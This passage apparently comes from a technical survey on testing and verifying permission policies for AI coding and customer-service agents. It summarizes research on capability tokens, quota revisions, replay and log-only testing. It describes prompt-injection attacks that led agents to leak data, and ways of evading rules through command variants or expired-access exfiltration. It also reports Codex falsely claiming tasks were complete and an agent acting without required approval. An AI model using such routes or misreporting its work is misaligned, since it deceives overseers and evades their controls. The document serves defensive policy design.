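In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built an agent authorization layer whose rules contain more than a pattern and a decision. An agent has no standing permission to use a tool, so for each call it states what it intends to do and requests a capability, a signed token that covers one action on one resource for a short time and a limited number of calls. A gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the MCP server.

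AgentCap issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

- AgentCap hasn't isolated the agent after suspicious behaviour.
- The policy's catalogue contains the capability.
- Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, have support from a trusted source.
- The policy permits the stated intent for this capability.
- The agent's trust score, which falls after refusals, is high enough.
- The agent already holds every prerequisite capability in the same session.
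- The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

The last two can contradict each other. If one rule requires the agent to hold $p$ to obtain capability $k$, and another forbids holding $p$ and $k$ together, no sequence of requests can obtain $k$. AgentCap's pre-deployment analyser found such a contradiction in a customer-service policy, where it made `delete_customer` unreachable. Each rule is sensible alone, and the engine would enforce both correctly, so without this check the fault would show only when legitimate deletions failed.

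The analyser compares capabilities in pairs. In the customer-service policy, it found that six of the 28 pairs were forbidden. In a banking policy, where the authors had first corrected a similar fault, it found that nine of the 55 pairs were forbidden and confirmed that all six declared workflows could obtain the capabilities they needed. Neither policy allowed an agent to hold access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside at the same time. But if expired tokens no longer count as held, an agent could still leak data by reading it, waiting for its access to expire, and then requesting the channel with the data still in its context.

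Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao support these results with 593 tests and the analyser's output, not a machine-checked proof. They also measured attacks on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, in which planted text tries to redirect an agent:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss on tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
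| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

Each result comes from a single run. The AgentDojo policies were fixed before testing but were written from the benchmark's own task descriptions, so a policy for less predictable work might block more legitimate calls. The checks take a median of less than 0.2 milliseconds per step. AgentCap's guarantee assumes that the engine, the gateway and the signing keys are secure and that every call passes through them.

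### Agenra and permissions that run out

The set model assumes that a policy gives the same call the same decision each time. This assumption fails when a permission has a quota, because earlier calls affect the decisions on later ones. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that widening such a permission can break work that used to succeed.

Take a task that may delete files x and y once each. The policy grants one deletion of y and, second in the list, one deletion of x. The engine charges each call to the first matching grant with quota left. Now someone widens the first grant to cover either file:

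| Sequence of calls | Old policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| delete x, then y | both run | the deletion of x uses the first grant, and the engine refuses y |
| delete x, then x again | the engine refuses the second | both run |

The change blocks a legitimate sequence of calls and permits a forbidden one. A check of individual calls misses the blocked sequence, because every single request that the old policy permits at the start is still permitted.

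Agenra therefore compares sequences. If $\text{Adm}(P)$ is the set of call sequences that policy $P$ admits from a fresh start, a revision $P'$ preserves existing work when

$$\text{Adm}(P) \subseteq \text{Adm}(P')$$

Call sequences can have any length, so a checker can't list them all. It looks for a relation between the old quota counters and the new ones that includes their starting values. Whenever the counters are related and the old policy allows a call, the new policy must allow it too, and the resulting counters must also be related. By induction, the new policy then allows every sequence the old one did. Raising a quota, adding a grant at the end or swapping two grants that never match the same call always meets these conditions.

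The authors proved this result in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical argument by computer. The monitor that decides on live calls runs the same Lean functions, compiled, so the proof covers much of the code in use. It rests on several assumptions:

- The monitor finishes each call before it starts the next.
- Tools and other services return the same results under both policies.
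- The Python code that translates policies and passes on calls is correct.
- Each revision applies to a fresh task, not one that has already used part of its quota.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test the checker. It certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke it. They caution that the set isn't a representative sample of real changes. In a separate timing test, checking the accepted cases took a median of 70 to 142 milliseconds.

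They also tested a real change, in which the open-source application builder Dyad raised its quota of free messages from five to ten. The checker certified the change. But when they ran Dyad's own quota functions, they found that Dyad refunds failed messages and resets the quota after a time, and their model does neither. The certificate therefore applies only to successful messages within one quota period.

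A revision can preserve existing work and still be unsafe. In the paper's main example, an agent may send a person named Alice one message summarizing a private report. Doubling the send quota preserves every sequence of actions the old rules allowed, but it also permits a second message.

For such questions, Agenra can search all sequences up to a fixed number of events and report separately whether any forbidden sequence exists and whether any useful one does. Both results are needed because a policy that refuses everything allows no forbidden sequences, but no useful ones either. In the report task, the shortest useful sequence had six events. The search grows quickly with the number of events, from 66,575 visited states in under a second for six events to 12.3 million in about two and a half minutes for eight.

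In trials with live models, an attack made one unguarded model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra stopped all of these, but so did a simple hand-written guard. Agenra's distinctive contribution is checking revisions, not better protection against known attacks.

### Effects and intentions outside the proof

A proof about a policy covers calls only as the formal model represents them. A checker can prove that the example policy never permits a command that starts with `git push --force` followed by more text. But that proof doesn't cover call 4, which puts the option at the end, or `git push origin +main`, where the plus sign also forces the push. To prove that no forced push runs without approval, someone would have to describe every form of the command that has this effect. For `npm test`, describing every form of the command wouldn't be enough to prove what it does, because its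 effect depends on a script in the project.

Agenra has the same limit. The Agenra paper reports that when a batch tool was registered with fewer effects than it had, the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

The engine can also differ from its model. Cedar's developers run random inputs through both their Lean model and the Rust code that applications use, and compare the results. These comparisons, together with random tests of the Rust code alone, uncovered nearly two dozen bugs. If a harness lacks such tests, there is less reason to trust that a proof about the model applies to the program people run.

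A policy can pass every check for anomalies and still be wrong. A policy whose only rule is `allow shell *` has no conflicts, redundancy or unreachable rules, but it is over-broad if its author meant to allow only some shell commands. The checks can't detect this because the rule set doesn't record what the author meant.

A solver can help if someone writes the intention down as a second policy. Zelkova's users can state an upper limit in the policy language, and the solver then checks that the real policy stays within it. In the example, the limit might be that only `git status`, `git log` and `git diff` run without a prompt. The solver could then find that rule A also allows `git clean -f`, which deletes files that git doesn't track.

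The stated intention can also be incomplete. Agenra's first policy for the report task required a public message addressed to Alice, but did not require its text to come from the step that removes private fields. In a replay of calls captured during the attacks, that policy allowed five whose text came from another source. A new rule about the text's origin blocked all five. An agent could still pass an attacker's text through the field-removal step and send the result, until another rule limited what that step may receive.

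## Testing a policy change before it is enforced

Suppose the developers working under the example policy are tired of approving pushes, and one of them proposes deleting rule B. A solver can find calls whose decision would change, but it can't measure how often agents make them. The team has to test the change on realistic calls to find that out. They can start with example commands stored beside the rules, then replay calls from a log, then evaluate the new policy on live calls without enforcing it, and finally enforce it for a small share of agents. The later tests are more realistic but slower, and the last one applies the new rules to real work.

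### Examples stored beside a rule

The example commands in a Codex rule, which OpenAI calls inline unit tests, go in two fields. The `match` field lists commands that the pattern should match, and `not_match` lists commands that it shouldn't. Rule C might look like this:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push", "--force"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    match = ["git push --force origin main"],
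    not_match = ["git push origin main"],
)
```

According to OpenAI, Codex validates these examples when it loads the file. If an author who believed the rule stops every forced push added call 4, `git push origin main --force`, to the `match` list, validation would fail because the pattern covers only the start of the command. The author would then learn of the gap before relying on the rule.

Such examples check whether a rule's pattern matches a call, but not what the whole policy decides. A rule that allows `git push origin` would pass a `match` test for call 2 even though rule B makes the allow rule unreachable. Deleting a rule also deletes its examples, so if the only test for call 2 is stored in rule B, no test fails when someone removes rule B.

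Tests of decisions therefore belong in a separate file. The command `codex execpolicy check` takes one or more rule files and a shell command, and prints the strictest decision and all matching rules as JSON. A team can run it on a list of commands with expected decisions whenever someone proposes a change. If the expected decision for call 2 is a prompt, deleting rule B makes the test fail. The change may still be right, but its author has to edit the expected decision too, where a reviewer will see it.

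The command's output contains no decision when no rule matches, according to *codex-execpolicy*, a description of the rule engine in a copy of Codex's source code. For `npm test`, which no rule matches, it would show an empty list of rules, and settings outside the rule file determine what happens in practice. The engine also has an option for treating `/usr/bin/git` as `git`. If a test sets this option differently from the harness, it can pass even though the tested command gets a different decision in real use.

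SecureAuth's *Policies* describes a gateway between agents and MCP servers. The gateway's rule editor creates test cases from the agents and servers already connected, and updates the number that pass as the author types. It also warns when existing rules cover the same tools. SecureAuth says in one place that the gateway skips a rule whose condition causes an error, and in another that a deny rule with such a condition still denies. An administrator can test which is correct by writing a deny rule that refers to a missing argument and sending a call that the rule should stop.

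A set of tests can pass without testing every rule. One way to find the untested rules is to remove each rule in turn and see whether any test call gets a different decision. With $T$ as the set of test calls, the tests cover rule $r$ if

$$\exists c \in T : D_{P \setminus \{r\}}(c) \neq D_P(c)$$

Under strictest-wins, the six example calls cover four of the five rules. Removing A changes the decision on call 1, removing B changes calls 2 and 4, removing C changes call 3, and removing E changes call 5. Removing D changes nothing, because the only file read among the six is `repo/.env`, which rule E denies with or without D. A test that reads `repo/README.md` would cover rule D. Removing each rule in turn to see whether a decision changes is a simple form of mutation testing, in which testers introduce faults and check that some test fails.

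Even full coverage doesn't show that a pattern is broad enough. Call 3 covers rule C, but the rule doesn't match call 4. The tests should also include calls that a rule should match but might not, such as the same operation with its options in a different order.

### Whether calls reach the policy

A test that passes a call directly to the engine can succeed even if the harness never consults the engine for some tools, or sends the arguments in a different field from the one the rule reads. Markus Eisele describes both faults in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*. He wanted an agent to edit only source and test files, so he attached a hook with a path rule to the tool `write_file`. The agent made its two edits with another tool, `apply_diff`, and neither went through the hook. When he extended the hook to four editing tools, it blocked a permitted edit because the arguments weren't in the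 field the documentation specified.

A team can test the whole system by asking the agent, in a disposable copy of the project, to make a forbidden edit with each tool that can write files, including the shell. The team then checks both the decision log and the files on disk.

The product itself may also fail to follow its settings. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) gave commercial agents access to data or tools and repeated the same tasks under each permission setting, using a fresh session each time. It also repeated the tasks after revoking permissions. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the policy was to always ask, and the study reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. In Claude Cowork, an old task kept its permission to delete files after a new task began, contrary to the warning on the permission prompt.

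Such a test can also become outdated. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that, in one tested pair of components, edits did not reach the policy after a fresh start. It recommends checking again after such operations that a covered edit reaches the policy. In the same study, however, after someone saved an allow rule, the Claude Code plugin Hookify still evaluated both test commands and refused a destructive deletion.

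### Replaying recorded calls

A replay evaluates the proposed policy on calls that agents made earlier. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* documents the procedure for people's and programs' access to cloud resources:

1. Retrieve the access attempts of the last 90 days.
2. Evaluate each attempt under the current policy.
3. Evaluate each attempt under the proposed policy.
4. List the attempts whose results differ.

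Step 2 is needed even though the log usually contains the original decision, because the policy may have changed since then. A comparison with the old decisions would mix those earlier changes with the proposed one. Uber built a similar simulator for access between its internal services and replays the current policy for the same reason.

ai-tool-guard's *Policy* documents a library function that checks an agent's recorded tool calls against a policy without running any tools. The function counts the calls for each decision and lists those that the policy would deny or send to a person. It evaluates one policy at a time, so a team has to run it on both the old and new policies and compare the results. Calls that only the new policy allows are missing from the new policy's list, which makes them easy to overlook.

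The example policy shows what a replay can find. The numbers are invented. The log holds 1,000 calls, each of which is one of the six examples, and the engine uses strictest-wins. The last column shows the results for a revised draft in which the author also changes rule C to deny `git push *--force*`.

| Call | Times in log | Current policy | B deleted | B deleted, C widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
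| 1. `git status` | 600 | allow | allow | allow |
| 2. `git push origin main` | 40 | ask | allow | allow |
| 3. `git push --force origin main` | 2 | deny | deny | deny |
| 4. `git push origin main --force` | 3 | ask | allow | deny |
| 5. read `repo/.env` | 55 | deny | deny | deny |
| 6. `npm test` | 300 | ask | ask | ask |
| Total allow / ask / deny | 1,000 | 600 / 343 / 57 | 643 / 300 / 57 | 640 / 300 / 60 |

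Deleting rule B removes 43 prompts, as the developers wanted. But 3 of the 43 calls are force pushes that rule C doesn't match. Rule B used to send them to a person, and without it they run. If rule C is widened to match them, it denies those 3 calls, and the other 40 still run without a prompt.

The revised draft has two more faults, which the replay can't reveal because neither of the affected commands appears in the log. First, the draft denies `git push --force-with-lease origin main`, a safer command than `git push --force`, where the current policy would ask a person. Second, it doesn't cover `-f`, git's short form of `--force`. With rule B gone, `git push -f origin main` matches only rule A and runs without a prompt. The draft is therefore looser than the current policy for this command, even though its author was trying to block force pushes.

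A different draft could give the same decisions on all 1,000 replayed calls without the second fault. Suppose the author deletes A and B, allows exactly `git status` and `git push origin main`, and keeps the wider rule C. No rule then matches `git push -f origin main`, so the default sends that call to a person. The author needs a hand-written test or a solver to find this difference between the two drafts.

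### What to report from a replay

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals, so the report should count calls by their old and new decisions together. For the draft with rule B deleted and rule C widened, the table is:

| | New: allow | New: ask | New: deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: allow | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Old: ask | 40 | 300 | 3 |
| Old: deny | 0 | 0 | 57 |

The report should list each of the 40 calls that move from ask to allow, because a reviewer can't judge these loosened calls from a count. In the first draft, such a list would have shown the three forced pushes among the ordinary ones.

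If the report groups repeated calls, it has to keep their full arguments. Uber stores only distinct combinations of actor, action and resource, which keeps its replays fast and suits rules about which service may call which. A harness that stored calls 2, 3 and 4 this way might reduce them all to "the agent pushed to `origin`", and the replay could then no longer test rule C.

The report should also list calls that the new policy refuses but the old one didn't, so that someone can check whether they were legitimate. In this example, those are the three uses of call 4. A log that includes people's answers to the prompts helps with this check. If a developer approved all three uses to repair a branch, the new rule would block work that the team considers acceptable.

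Rules that the log never exercised need a list as well. Under the current policy, the 1,000 calls exercise the rules as follows, where a rule decides a call if removing it would change the decision:

| Rule | Calls it matches | Calls it decides |
|---|---|---|
| A: allow `git *` | 645 | 600 |
| B: ask `git push *` | 45 | 43 |
| C: deny `git push --force *` | 2 | 2 |
| D: allow read `repo/**` | 55 | 0 |
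| E: deny read `**/.env` | 55 | 55 |

Rule D matches 55 calls but decides none of them, so a report that counted only matches would make the rule look well tested. The replay supports no conclusion about changing rule D, even with a thousand calls in the log.

At Uber, the author of a change can wait about 30 seconds for the report, and the reviewer sees it next to the change. The reviewer can refresh an outdated report or replay several pending changes together. Uber automatically replays only changes that remove access, which make up about 10% of manual changes, because removing the wrong access can cause an outage. For agents, changes that grant access should also trigger an automatic replay, since a wrong one may let a harmful command run unnoticed.

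### What the log has to contain

A replay can only be as accurate as the recorded calls. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a log designed partly for replay. Each entry contains the input, the decision, the time and the policy revision. If a rule depended on something that can change, such as the answer to a web request, the log can store that answer too. Open Policy Agent omits these stored answers when an entry would exceed the size limit.

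Logs of tool calls may contain passwords and other secrets, so teams often remove some fields. Replaying an incomplete command can then give the wrong decision, because the missing text might have matched a rule. Open Policy Agent lists the removed or altered fields in each log entry, so teams can identify incomplete calls. Teams can also configure it not to log certain decisions, and it drops entries that exceed a set rate. If the log leaves out all allowed calls, for example, a replay can't show which of them a stricter rule would block.

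Google Cloud's simulator has separate categories for results it can't determine, such as "access potentially revoked". It can't evaluate conditions attached to a grant of access, so it reports the result as unknown. It also lists permissions for resource types it doesn't support. An agent team could likewise report incomplete calls separately instead of counting them as unchanged.

Google Cloud's simulation fails if the project has more than 5,000 log entries for the 90 days. The *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access* command uses only the most recent 1,000 entries. A busy agent could fill those 1,000 entries with routine calls, so the replay would miss a rare deletion from the week before.

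A rule that depends on runtime state can be replayed reliably only if the log records that state, such as the read-only mode that Jin and colleagues describe. In ai-tool-guard, a rule's condition can use information about the conversation, but the format for recorded calls has no field for it, so a replay may give a different result from the live engine. File paths cause similar problems. If a symbolic link led to `.env` last week and leads to a harmless file today, a replay that follows the link today will not reproduce the refusal.

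When permissions have quotas, a replay has to keep the calls in order and update the counters after each one. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues used replay to confirm every workflow that their test revisions broke. Resetting the counters before each call would have hidden these failures. Their monitor counts a permitted call against the quota even if the tool fails, so the log has to include failed attempts.

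When a policy hides a denied tool from the model, as in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the log contains no calls to that tool. If a team replays this log to test deleting the deny rule, the report shows no change, even though the deletion could let the agent use the tool.

### Log-only mode on live calls

In log-only mode, the engine evaluates the new policy on live calls and records its decisions, but the harness continues to enforce the old policy. This avoids many gaps in the recorded state, because the engine evaluates each call with the files, mode and user present at that moment. Log-only mode is slower than replay, because each draft needs time to collect calls, while a team can replay ten drafts in an afternoon.

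Amazon Bedrock AgentCore offers a log-only mode for testing agent policies. Its policy feature became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway intercepts agents' tool calls and evaluates them against Cedar policies. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to add a single policy without enforcing it. The engine decides each call using only the active policies, then records which log-only policies matched and which would have changed the decision.

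AWS calls the number of changed decisions the key signal for whether to enforce the policy, and says that a sustained zero means the policy won't block current traffic. Interpreting that number also requires the number of matches. A policy that matches thousands of calls but changes no decisions may be redundant. If it matches no calls, its pattern may be faulty, or the agents may not have made a relevant call yet. AWS separately counts incomplete evaluations, which may be missing some matches or changes.

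AgentCore tests each log-only policy against the active policies, but not against other log-only policies. Suppose no active policy permits a call, and a team adds a permit policy and a forbid policy that both match it, each in log-only mode. The permit policy alone would change the decision from deny to allow, but the forbid policy's count of changed decisions stays at zero because the call is already denied. Once the team enforces both, the forbid policy blocks the call. If the team discards the forbid policy because of its zero count and enforces only the permit policy, AgentCore will allow a call the team meant to block.

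The log-only mode for single policies is also better suited to testing additions than removals. If rule B were a Cedar forbid policy, switching it from active to log-only would immediately stop it from blocking pushes. The log would record the pushes that the rule would have refused, but they would already have run. To test a removal safely, the harness has to evaluate both the complete old policy and the complete new one, and enforce only the old one.

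When a team tests an additional policy in log-only mode, that policy blocks nothing, but the active ones still apply. AgentCore also has a second `LOG_ONLY` setting, for the whole engine, which stops the gateway from enforcing any policies, including active ones. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends testing in this mode before enforcement to avoid unintended refusals. That advice suits an organisation whose agents already work without a policy. If the tools can delete data or send money, the team should run the test on harmless copies or keep another protection in place.

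An older example is Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*. Kubernetes manages programs on a cluster of servers, and an admission policy checks requests to change the cluster. A separate object, the binding, determines where the policy applies and what happens when a request violates it. Deny blocks the request, Audit allows it and records the violation, and Warn allows it and sends a warning to whoever made it. DevOpsCube recommends starting a new policy with Warn.

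A warning would test an agent differently from a silent log. If the harness passes the warning to the model, the model may change its next request. The team might learn how the model reacts to the rule, but the calls after the warning no longer show what the agent would have done without it.

An ask decision is harder to test than a deny decision. If the new policy would ask about a call that the old one allows, the log can record the prompt that would have appeared, but not how the person would have answered. The team can estimate how many interruptions the change would cause, but has to guess how many calls people would refuse.

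### Enforcing the change for a few agents first

A team can then enforce the new policy for a small group of agents and watch for problems. In AWS's AgentCore, a policy engine can serve several gateways, and the administrator can set each one to enforce decisions or only log them. A team could enforce the policy at the gateway for its test agents and keep the others in log-only mode.

Kubernetes does the same with several bindings for one policy. An administrator can use Deny for test environments and Audit for all others, then switch the second binding to Deny once the results look good. Loosening a rule takes more care because a request has to pass every binding that matches it. A looser binding for the test group has no effect until the administrator excludes that group from the stricter one. For the same reason, testing without rule B under strictest-wins requires removing the rule from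 the test group's policy.

The team should assign whole sessions or developers to the new policy, not individual calls. Otherwise the new policy might deny a push and the old one allow the retry seconds later. The team should also decide in advance what to measure and what would trigger a rollback. Useful measures include new denials, prompts that people reject, tasks that agents fail to finish, and attempts to get a denied result another way.

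Staged enforcement can miss problems too. Uber introduced its simulator because, even when access rules were rolled out one zone at a time, a faulty rollback trigger or unusual traffic could let a bad policy reach every zone. In an earlier incident, an accidental change to one service's access policy stopped Uber Eats customers from modifying their orders.

A small test group also makes few of the rarer calls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents make 1,000 calls a day, 5 of them forced pushes, and the new policy applies to 5% of sessions. The test group would then attempt a forced push about once every four days, so a two-day trial would probably include none.

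If the new policy is too strict, the test group loses some work, but if it is too loose, an agent in the group can do real damage, however small the group is. The team should therefore have the git server reject forced pushes before starting a trial without rule B.

### After the first changed decision

Recorded calls depend on what happened earlier in the session. Suppose an agent requested call 4, a developer approved it, and the agent then ran `git status` and finished. Under the revised draft, the engine would refuse call 4, and the agent might then stop, explain the problem, or try `git push -f`. The recorded `git status` doesn't show which it would do.

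After the first call whose outcome changes, a replay still gives the correct decision for each recorded call if it uses the right state, but it can't show that the agent would have made those calls. Changing a decision from ask to allow may leave the outcome the same if the person approved the original call. If the person refused, the rest of the session would probably have been different.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, designed an experiment with this limit in mind. He let a model read a document with planted instructions and recorded its next request. He then submitted that exact request under four authorization policies, resetting the tools and data before each one, so random variation in the model's output couldn't affect the comparison. When a policy refused the request, he gave the model one more decision under that policy, but didn't treat those later results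 as directly comparable.

The models' reactions to a refusal varied widely. Under one policy that limited actions and resources to the task, Qwen3 4B continued safely after all 113 refusals, and Mistral 7B after only 83 of 154. "Safely" means that the model made a permitted call that succeeded or made no call. Hagverdiyev didn't check whether the models completed the task. He also tested only five small models on tasks he wrote himself, so the rates may not apply to the agents a team uses. But the variation shows that a team replaying a refusal can't assume one standard reaction.

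The experiment also shows why a count of refusals can overstate the harm a policy prevents. After reading the planted text, the five models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. The policies with limits refused all of them. Under the broadest policy, which set no limits on actions or resources, only 1,649 ran, and the other 405 failed for other reasons. A replay that evaluates only the rules would count all 2,054 as stopped by the policy.

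### Calls too rare to appear

A dry run may find no harmful call because such calls are impossible, or because they are rare. Suppose each call has the same small probability $p$ of being harmful, and the calls are independent. The probability of seeing none in $n$ calls is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which that probability equals 5%:

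$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the log of 1,000 calls, the limit is about 0.3%, so pushes with `-f` could be as common as call 4 even though none appear in the log.

The same formula shows how long a log-only test should run. To have a 95% chance of seeing a type of call that occurs once in 10,000 calls, the team needs to log about 30,000 calls, which takes a month at 1,000 calls a day.

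Real calls aren't independent, so these figures are too optimistic. An agent that uses `-f` once may use it again in the same session, and a developer's instructions can cause it to recur across all of that developer's sessions. If the 1,000 calls come from 50 sessions, counting sessions is safer. Even if the sessions are independent, finding no `-f` in 50 of them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% of sessions. Hagverdiyev likewise treats ten repetitions of one scenario as information about that scenario, not as ten separate scenarios, and doesn't interpret zero observed failures as a zero probability of failure.

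The estimate also applies only while agents keep behaving as they did when the team collected the log. A new model, a new tool or an attacker's planted instructions can lead agents to make calls often that never appeared in the log. For calls with serious consequences, such as `git push -f`, the team should write tests by hand instead of waiting for the calls to appear in the log.

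## What controlled experiments measured

A dry run shows how a new policy would treat calls agents already make. It takes an experiment to find out whether agents do less harm under the policy and how much of their ordinary work they still finish. The simplest design compares an enforced rule with an instruction file.

### An instruction file and an enforced gate

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, planned this comparison for four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. He wrote a 278-word rules file and published his hypotheses and analysis code before the first run. The agents worked in small repositories that contained the rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or neither. Dhuri switched off the products' own permission prompts, so the results don't cover the vendors' allow, ask and deny rules.

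In 180 of the runs, three of the agents also faced one of four boundaries. These involved a forbidden route around a service that had refused a request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send an access token elsewhere, and a recommendation to install an invented package. For all but the package, Dhuri built a gate, a filter that blocks listed requests to a mock service and logs each attempt.

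He meant to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate. He discloses that, because of an error in his script, they ran only with the gate, and the neutral-file condition ran only without it. The data therefore can't show how often agents with the rules file would have crossed an open boundary, or whether the file would have made them cross it less often. A difference between the neutral-file runs and the others could come from the file or from the gate.

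Attempts to cross a boundary can still be compared behind the gate, because the agents with and without the rules file faced the same gate. Agents tried to cross in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request. With the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused them in 3 of those. These numbers are too small to show whether the rules file has an effect. Each boundary had 15 runs per condition, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set for a verdict. In six of the gated runs, the gate also removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it.

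One measure did differ between runs with and without the file. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found in the repository. In the five runs with it, the token never reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt to use it. The file may have changed OpenCode's behaviour, but five runs are too few to establish that.

The clearest result came from two conflicting instructions in the file. One required a unique key for any request a program might send twice, and another required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. On ordinary tasks without a gate, Codex added the key to operations whose tasks hadn't mentioned it, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported the task complete although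 fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

Dhuri ran each combination once, and those 11 steps come from four repositories, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the experiment shows a practical difference between instructions and a policy, because each model resolved the conflict itself, whereas a policy engine applies a fixed order of precedence.

### Rules that a language model writes

South and colleagues left open how reliably a language model can turn a person's instructions into rules. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured this for written company policies. Their compiler works in four steps:

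1. A program splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, five times over. It has to choose conditions from a fixed vocabulary that people prepared.
3. A program checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects faulty ones.
4. The compiler keeps the rules on which most of the five attempts agree.

The model was Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. The compiler was tested on two policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent does customer service for an airline or a shop and another model plays the customer. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop.

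One of the faulty rules came from a clause requiring the agent to authenticate each customer at the start. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so every conversation would have stalled. Other rules depended on an argument that the tool didn't have.

Yu and colleagues switched off the checks for a separate set of proposals, and 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better model doesn't remove the need for checking. Because the checks examine rules one at a time, two rules can pass and still block each other. AgentCap's analyser checks for this kind of contradiction.

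Once checked, the model's rules performed about as well as hand-written ones. Agents completed 47.6% of airline tasks under Gemma's 10 rules, 42.8% under the 16 hand-written rules, and 46.4% under the larger model's rules. Only the difference between Gemma's rules and the hand-written ones was statistically significant, and the paper claims neither superiority nor equivalence.

A rule can pass every check and still be too broad. From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the compiler produced a rule that blocks the flight-update tool for basic economy bookings. But the same tool also changes the cabin, which the policy allows for these bookings. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it. It was found only after another model reviewed the refusals and its objections were checked against the records, which confirmed four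 wrong refusals. A replay exposed a different misreading in a trial policy for a telephone company, where a rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

### Facts and approvals

The gate's rules are either prohibitions, which block a call while a condition holds, or preconditions, which block a call until a condition holds. If a fact needed to check the condition is missing, a prohibition lets the call through but a precondition blocks it. The compiler therefore generally uses preconditions for clauses about approval.

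The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If planted text leads the agent to claim that the user has approved a payment, the claim doesn't count as an approval. This protection depends on trustworthy tool records, and the experiments didn't include an attacker who could alter them.

An approval covers one attempted change, even if the attempt fails. This prevents a retry from differing from what the customer approved, but it means the agent has to ask again. In one recorded conversation, the customer approved a booking, the tool rejected it because of a formatting error, and the agent retried without asking. The gate blocked the second call, and the agent passed the customer to a human colleague instead of asking again.

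The table shows results with Gemma as the agent, over 250 airline and 456 shop conversations. "Changes" are calls that altered data, excluding any that a gate stopped.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| The same, if one approval may cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
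| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Yu and colleagues counted violations using the hand-written rules. If they had used the compiled rules that the gate enforced, the gate would have scored well by definition. The count covers only the encoded clauses, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop.

The third row shows how much the results depend on what counts as approval. Both policies require the customer's explicit confirmation before a change, but don't say whether one "yes" can cover a list of announced changes. The gate reduces violations on either reading. On the lenient reading, where one "yes" is enough, agents without a gate broke the airline's policy about half as often as on the strict one. The shop's gain in the last row also nearly disappears, because the figure without a gate rises to 47.1%.

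The same question affects the count of wrong refusals. The reviewing model examined 109 calls that the gate would have refused in runs that succeeded without it, and judged 57 permissible. In 48 of those cases, it objected that an earlier approval should have covered the call. Of the other nine, the gate was right about six, according to the records, and wrong about three, which were all cabin changes. Anyone who writes an ask rule has to decide how long an approval lasts, since that decision can affect far more calls than an error in a pattern.

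To measure reliability, the benchmark repeats each task. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimated chance that $k$ trials all succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the tasks. For the airline, the gain on a single trial is within the margin of error, but for three trials the figure rises from 23.0% to 37.0%, which is statistically significant. The shop shows no significant change.

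In this benchmark, agents complete more tasks when a gate refuses some of their calls, because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state and the task fails. In a run with a different agent model, Llama 3.3, the completion rate on airline tasks rose from 22.8% to 46.8% with the gate, while the number of changes fell from 413 to 28. The higher rate corresponds to 117 successful conversations. At most 28 of them can have included a change, so in at least 89 the agent succeeded without changing anything. A similar gain is unlikely for a team whose users mostly make permissible requests.

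### What protection costs in lost work

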